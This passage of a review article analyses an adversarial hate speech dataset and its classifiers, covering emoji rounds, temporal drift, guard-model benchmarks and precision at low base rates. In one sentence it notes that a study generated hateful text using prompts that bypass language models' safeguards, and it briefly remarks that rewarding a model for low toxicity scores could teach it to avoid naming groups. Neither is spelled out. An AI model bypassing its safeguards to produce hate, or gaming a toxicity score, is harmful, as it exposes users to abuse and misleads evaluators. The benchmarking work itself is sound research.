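The hate speech project stopped after four rounds, but each was about 18 times as large as a round in Wallace and colleagues' experiment, so it is unclear which stage of that experiment the project resembles. Wallace and colleagues' training and test sentences also concerned the same ten passages, which makes their test easier than one on new topics. Their group writing against a fixed model fooled it at a roughly constant rate, while the rate for the retrained model fell, so they could attribute the fall to retraining. Vidgen and colleagues had no group that kept writing against M1.

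Kiela and colleagues respond to the objection about unnatural data by recommending that ordinary data, preferably from natural sources, be added in both training and testing, and that the test sets of earlier rounds stay in use. They also suggest giving writers real sentences to edit. In Dynabench's sentiment task, people who edited real reviews produced more varied language than people who started from scratch. R3 and R4 similarly started from real posts. This makes the texts more realistic, but it does not show whether the writers needed a model. Kiela and colleagues think a model in the loop is obviously valuable for testing, but that its value for training is less clear.

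### The emoji rounds

In May and June 2021, a team that included Vidgen and Thrush continued the project with three more rounds, R5 to R7, on hate expressed with emoji. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) report in *HATEMOJI* that ten trained annotators produced 5,912 texts in three weeks, half of them perturbations. Each original text had to contain at least one emoji. The first target model was trained on R0 to R4 and used DeBERTa, a newer architecture than RoBERTa.

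The model had seen few emoji in training, and annotators fooled it with more than 60% of their original entries in R5. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a rise of 35 points over R4. The true rise is probably smaller, because the published R4 rate includes perturbations and their R5 rate does not. After the model was retrained on R5, its error rate fell by 24 points in R6 and by only one more point in R7.

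The test scores follow the same pattern:

| Training data | F1 on emoji texts (R5–R7) | F1 on earlier texts (R1–R4) |
|---|---|---|
| R0–R4 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| R0–R5 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| R0–R6 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| R0–R7 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Training on about 2,000 new texts closed much of the gap with almost no loss of performance on plain text. The small differences between the last three models are weak evidence that any one of them is better, since the emoji test set has only 593 texts. Again, no comparison group wrote texts without a model, so ordinary examples of hate with emoji might have worked as well. The first model may have performed poorly mainly because its training data had so few of them.

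Kirk and colleagues also built HatemojiCheck, a suite of 3,930 simple test cases modelled on HateCheck. The model's accuracy on the suite rose from 78% to 88% after R5 and then levelled off, while Perspective scored 69%. The largest gain was on sentences in which one emoji replaces the group's name and another replaces the threat or insult. The model recognised 3% of these before the emoji rounds and between 70% and 79% afterwards.

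Even after six rounds of adversarial writing, the mere mention of a group could still be enough for a classifier to flag a harmless sentence. Some HatemojiCheck cases make a neutral sentence, such as "My new manager is a woman", hateful by adding a hostile emoji. After R5, the retrained model recognised 99% of these cases. But when the researchers removed the emoji, it correctly labelled only 45% of the neutral sentences as not hateful, and after R6 only 43%.

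## Use in content moderation and AI safety testing

### A hate classifier as a toxicity meter

Meta released the project's target models on Hugging Face, and the round 4 model, M4, became the site's most popular hate speech classifier. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 62 English-language detectors on the site had 98,861 downloads in one month, 65,880 of them for M4. Some of these downloads probably came from a Hugging Face tool that uses M4 by default to measure the toxicity of text.

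According to Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Toxicity*, the tool can return a score from 0 to 1 for each text, the highest score in a batch, or the share of texts that score at least 0.5. In the card's examples, "she went to the library" scores 0.0002 and "he is a douchebag" scores 0.8564. The second sentence insults one man without reference to any group, so it is not hate under the dataset's definition, and M4's high score is a confident mistake. The mistake happens to suit the tool's purpose because most people would call the sentence toxic.

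A classifier that followed the dataset's definition of hate perfectly would give personal insults scores near zero, so a developer could wrongly conclude that a chatbot that insults its users is harmless. M4 catches some personal insults by mistake, but there is no reason to expect it to catch them consistently. Further training to correct this mistake would make M4 better at detecting hate but less useful for measuring toxicity. The score also misses abuse of men and white people, which the annotators labelled as not hateful. Rewarding a language model for low scores would not reliably discourage these kinds of abuse, and it would encourage the model to avoid mentioning groups whose names trigger false positives.

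The default threshold of 0.5 comes from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset with toxicity scores from Perspective. A score of 0.5 from M4 may not indicate the same level of toxicity. Users can substitute another classifier, but they need to check that it suits their texts. In one of Hugging Face's examples, a Danish classifier scores the English sentence about the library at 0.0176 and the insult at 0.0203.

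### Text generated by language models

Developers often use such classifiers to screen the output of language models, although M4 was trained on human writing. Shen and colleagues tested eight detectors on generated text. They gave six language models positive, neutral and negative prompts about 34 identity groups, with the models' safeguards in place and with two prompts that bypass them. After removing refusals and other unusable answers, they had 7,838 texts and labelled 3,641 of them as hateful.

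M4 came third with a macro F1 of 0.825, behind TweetHate (0.864), a classifier trained on tweets, and OpenAI's moderation service (0.852). Perspective was just behind M4 at 0.821. M4 caught 84.5% of the hateful texts, and 79.3% of the texts it flagged were hateful. The scores varied widely with the source of the text:

| Source of the texts | M4 | Perspective | TweetHate | Annotators' agreement (alpha) |
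|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.840 | 0.951 |
| GPT-4 | 0.710 | 0.621 | 0.824 | 0.961 |
| Vicuna | 0.892 | 0.885 | 0.949 | 0.930 |
| Baichuan2 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.917 | 0.910 |
| Dolly2 | 0.784 | 0.809 | 0.787 | 0.714 |
| OPT | 0.687 | 0.715 | 0.731 | 0.610 |
| Human comments | 0.660 | 0.679 | 0.742 | – |

The annotators often disagreed about OPT's texts, so uncertain labels may explain part of the low scores there, but they cannot explain the drop on GPT-4, where agreement was highest. Shen and colleagues found swearing, for example as emphasis in a compliment, in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts but only 17% of GPT-3.5's. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, M4's score fell 13 points and Perspective's fell 26. M4's score may have fallen less because the R2 annotators wrote harmless texts with swearing.

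M4 did worse on human comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter than on text from any of the six models. The prompts were simple, which Shen and colleagues call the best case for the detectors, and the generated texts resemble one another more than human comments do. The benchmark also uses a United Nations definition of hate that makes no exception for dominant groups, and its 34 groups include straight people. Some of M4's errors may therefore be correct under M4's own definition. All six language models are now several generations old, and performance dropped on text from GPT-4, so the results may not hold for newer models.

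### Later posts and new words

Hate speech also changes as words acquire new meanings and new words appear. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models and classifiers on both kinds of change. They first used 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, from a collection of online attacks in Singapore, and averaged each model's macro F1 over the six years. They then used 341 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair contained a word or sense that emerged between 2020 and 2023, such as "doomscrolling", and the other had an older word in its place. Since both sentences mean the same thing, a classifier should give them the same label.

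Four of the 20 are the project's own classifiers, numbered r1 to r4 in the study. Meta's names for the released files, such as *roberta-hate-speech-dynabench-r3-target* (2022), indicate that these are the target models M1 to M4. If so, the study compares M1, trained only on older public datasets, with three models also trained on adversarial texts.

| Model | Macro F1 on Reddit posts | F1 on hateful posts, 2017 | F1 on hateful posts, 2022 | Pairs with different labels | Macro F1 on new-word test |
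|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.598 | 0.421 | 0.332 | 3.5% | 0.645 |
| M2 | 0.553 | 0.366 | 0.382 | 5.9% | 0.593 |
| M3 | 0.564 | 0.342 | 0.336 | 5.0% | 0.544 |
| M4 | 0.592 | 0.506 | 0.365 | 6.5% | 0.574 |
| Perspective | 0.635 | 0.494 | 0.443 | 2.9% | 0.707 |
| GPT-4o | 0.708 | 0.762 | 0.603 | 9.4% | 0.664 |

M3 and M4 trained on almost the same data but differ by 2.8 points on the Reddit posts, so small gaps may be due to chance. M1's half-point lead over M4 is therefore not evidence that adversarial training made the model worse. But M4's large gain over M1 on the R4 test set does not carry over to these posts. Di Bonaventura and colleagues see a parallel with the earlier results in question answering.

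The study lists June 2022 as the data cutoff for the first three classifiers. Tristan Thrush uploaded M3 to Hugging Face that month, but the annotators had finished writing in January 2021. The posts from 2021 and 2022 are therefore newer than the classifiers' training texts, so the test is harder than it appears from the listed dates.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues interpret the falling scores on hateful posts as a failure to keep up with language. Much of the fall may have a simpler cause. One small model in the study, FLAN-T5-small, caught no hateful posts in any year. If it labelled every post as harmless, its F1 on the harmless class depends only on the share *h* of harmless posts:

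F1 = 2*h* / (1 + *h*)

Its F1 rose from 0.67 in 2017 to 0.83 in 2022, which implies that hateful posts fell from about half of the sample to 29%. When a class becomes rarer, F1 on that class falls even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. These shares and the published scores for both classes suggest that GPT-4o caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years. M4's recall fell from about 37% to 30%, so it missed most hateful posts even in 2017. Some of those misses may reflect a difference in definition, because an online attack need not target a group.

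On the new-word test, M1 changed its label for about 12 pairs and M4 for about 22, a difference of only about ten pairs. A low rate of label changes is also weak evidence of quality by itself, since a program that always gives the same label never changes it. Perspective had both a low rate and the highest F1.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also tested whether a model's rank on the "Learning from the Worst" test set predicts its rank on the newer material. They used Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. The coefficient was −0.15 for the Reddit posts (90% interval −0.50 to 0.24) and −0.31 for the new words (−0.61 to 0.08). Both intervals include zero, so the results do not show that models with good scores on the dataset do worse elsewhere, but they make a strong positive relationship unlikely. Including M2 to M4 probably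 lowers the coefficients, because their training gave them an advantage on the dataset that they lacked on the other tests.

### A test for guard models

The dataset is also used to test guard models, which screen users' messages to a language model or its replies. For *GuardBench*, Bassani and Sanchez (2024) evaluated 13 models on 40 combined safety datasets. They excluded social network posts because these differ from what people write to a chatbot. They included the 4,120 test texts from "Learning from the Worst", under the name DynaHate, and treated them as prompts.

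The table gives F1 for the unsafe class, with HateCheck for comparison. The last row is the score of a program that flags everything.

| Model | Kind | F1 on the dataset | F1 on HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Guard model | 0.804 | 0.942 |
| MD-Judge | Guard model | 0.788 | 0.921 |
| Mistral 7B with MD-Judge's policy | General language model | 0.771 | 0.909 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Guard model | 0.766 | 0.945 |
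| Mistral 7B with its own policy | General language model | 0.712 | 0.879 |
| ToxiGen RoBERTa | Moderation classifier | 0.645 | 0.833 |
| Detoxify Unbiased | Moderation classifier | 0.567 | 0.761 |
| Toxic Chat T5 | Guard model | 0.421 | 0.562 |
| Flagging everything | – | 0.710 | 0.815 |

Prompted with its own policy, a list of forbidden content, Mistral barely beat a program that ignores the text. Replacing that list with MD-Judge's raised its score by six points without any training. Llama Guard 2 did worse than its predecessor on the dataset's adversarial texts but about equally well on HateCheck's simpler cases.

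A guard model can get a low score even when it applies its own policy correctly, because Bassani and Sanchez treated all non-hateful text as safe. For example, a threat against an individual is not hate under the dataset's definition, but the model's policy may well forbid it, and a model that flags the threat loses points.

Newer guard models vary just as much in how well they detect hate speech. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 of them on four other datasets. Qwen Guard caught 89% of the hate speech, while Llama Guard 4, a much larger model, caught 33%. All the safe texts came from RealToxicityPrompts and were classified as safe using an automatic score. The comparison therefore lacks safe texts deliberately written to resemble hate speech, which the "Learning from the Worst" annotators supplied.

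One of the 14, *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2026), introduced "DynaBench" to train and test guard models on rules that users write themselves. Despite the similar name, this benchmark is separate from both the Dynabench platform and the hate speech dataset.

### Current language models on the dataset

The best general models now do well on the dataset without training on it. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna a paraphrase of the dataset's definition, including its excluded groups. They also tested CoPE, a model trained to apply written policies, and several "decision models", which choose from a fixed set of answers. For comparison, they ran the models on HateCheck and on real comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, 24% of them hateful. The scores are macro F1:

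| Model | The dataset | Real comments | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.897 | 0.682 | 0.976 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.858 | 0.691 | 0.974 |
| Jev (decision model) | 0.826 | 0.691 | 0.960 |
| CoPE | 0.826 | 0.676 | 0.936 |
| Decider (decision model) | 0.586 | 0.801 | 0.730 |

Sol beat DistilBERT, a small classifier that the researchers trained on the dataset, by more than nine points. But Decider, which scored lowest in the table on the dataset, scored highest on real comments. The comments' labels follow a different definition of hate, so the reversal may reflect that difference as well as differences in ability. A platform that chose its model by the dataset score could still choose the wrong one. It is also unclear whether the language models' training data included the test texts, since the dataset has been public since 2021.

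Supplying the definition did not reliably help. On the dataset, CoPE scored 2.3 points lower with the definition than with a prompt that simply asked about hate speech. The definition changed 21% of the answers from a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen, correcting 7% of the texts and introducing errors in 14%. Recognising the type of hate also remains hard. Jev had a macro F1 of only 0.538 on the five types and "none", although a DistilBERT trained on the type labels scored lower, at 0.474.

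Paschalides and colleagues also found a flaw in the dataset's official split, which places some original texts in the training set and their perturbations in the test set, or the reverse. They removed 14.7% of the training texts to keep related texts together. Earlier scores on the official split may therefore be distorted, but it is unclear whether they are too high or too low. A model that has seen the original may recognise the topic and wording, but it will mislabel the perturbation if it relies on that resemblance.

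### Precision when hate is rare

More than half of the texts in the dataset are hateful, but hate is far rarer on social media. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from those posted on 21 September 2022. The sample covers eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, compared with 0.4% in the English sample.

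The researchers tested public classifiers, Perspective and two small language models. Average precision, which summarises precision across levels of recall, had a mean of 87.2% on HateCheck and 40% on academic datasets, but only 9.4% on the random tweets. The English sample contained only about 80 hateful tweets, so its scores are imprecise, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

Precision falls so far because hateful tweets are rare. M4's results on the generated texts that Shen and colleagues collected imply a recall of 84.5% and a false positive rate of about 19%. If it had the same rates on 100,000 English tweets, of which 400 were hateful, it would catch 338 of the hateful tweets but also flag about 19,000 of the 99,600 harmless ones. Its precision would be 338 out of 19,362 flagged tweets, or 1.7%. On a test set that is 55% hateful, the same rates give a precision of 84%.

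M4's real false positive rate on tweets would be lower, because all the generated texts concern identity groups, whereas most tweets do not. The table keeps recall at 84.5% and varies the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Precision if 55% of texts are hateful | Precision if 0.4% are hateful |
|---|---|---|
| 19.1% | 84% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 99% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 77% |

On the balanced set, a classifier with a false positive rate of 1% looks almost the same as one with a rate of 0.1%. On the tweets, three out of four of the first classifier's flags would be wrong, compared with fewer than one in four of the second's. The dataset cannot be used to measure this difference. Its test set has 1,852 harmless texts, so a rate of 0.1% would mean about two errors. The annotators also wrote many of those texts to be difficult to classify, so even a precise false positive rate on them would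 not apply to ordinary posts.

Tonneau and colleagues found that many false positives on real tweets were offensive posts that did not attack a group. Such posts were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hate, depending on the language. They made up almost a third of the 50 tweets per sample that the best classifier rated most hateful. Training on the dataset's harmless swearing and personal insults should help, but M4's score for "he is a douchebag" shows the problem remains.

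A platform can send flagged posts to human moderators instead of deleting them automatically, but the moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, or about 5.1 million a day in English, to catch more than 80% of the hate. If they read only 1%, they would catch between 20% and 40% of the hate in most of the samples. Political groups were among the most common targets in the tweets, but they are not on the list of identities that the "Learning from the Worst" annotators used.

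Stronger language models might raise fewer false alarms, but that test did not include them, and the available results on real posts are mixed. Paschalides and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna on posts from Twitter and Gab, 31% of which were hateful. It caught 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful. GPT-6 Sol also cost far more than Jev, at $1.18 per thousand HateCheck texts against about 3 cents. At those prices, screening the roughly 51 million English tweets posted in a day would cost about $60,000 with Sol and $1,700 with Jev. Sending only uncertain texts to the stronger model is cheaper. When the researchers sent Sol the 20% of texts about which Laya, a small decision model, was least confident, macro F1 on the dataset rose from 0.66 to 0.73, still well below Sol's own score.
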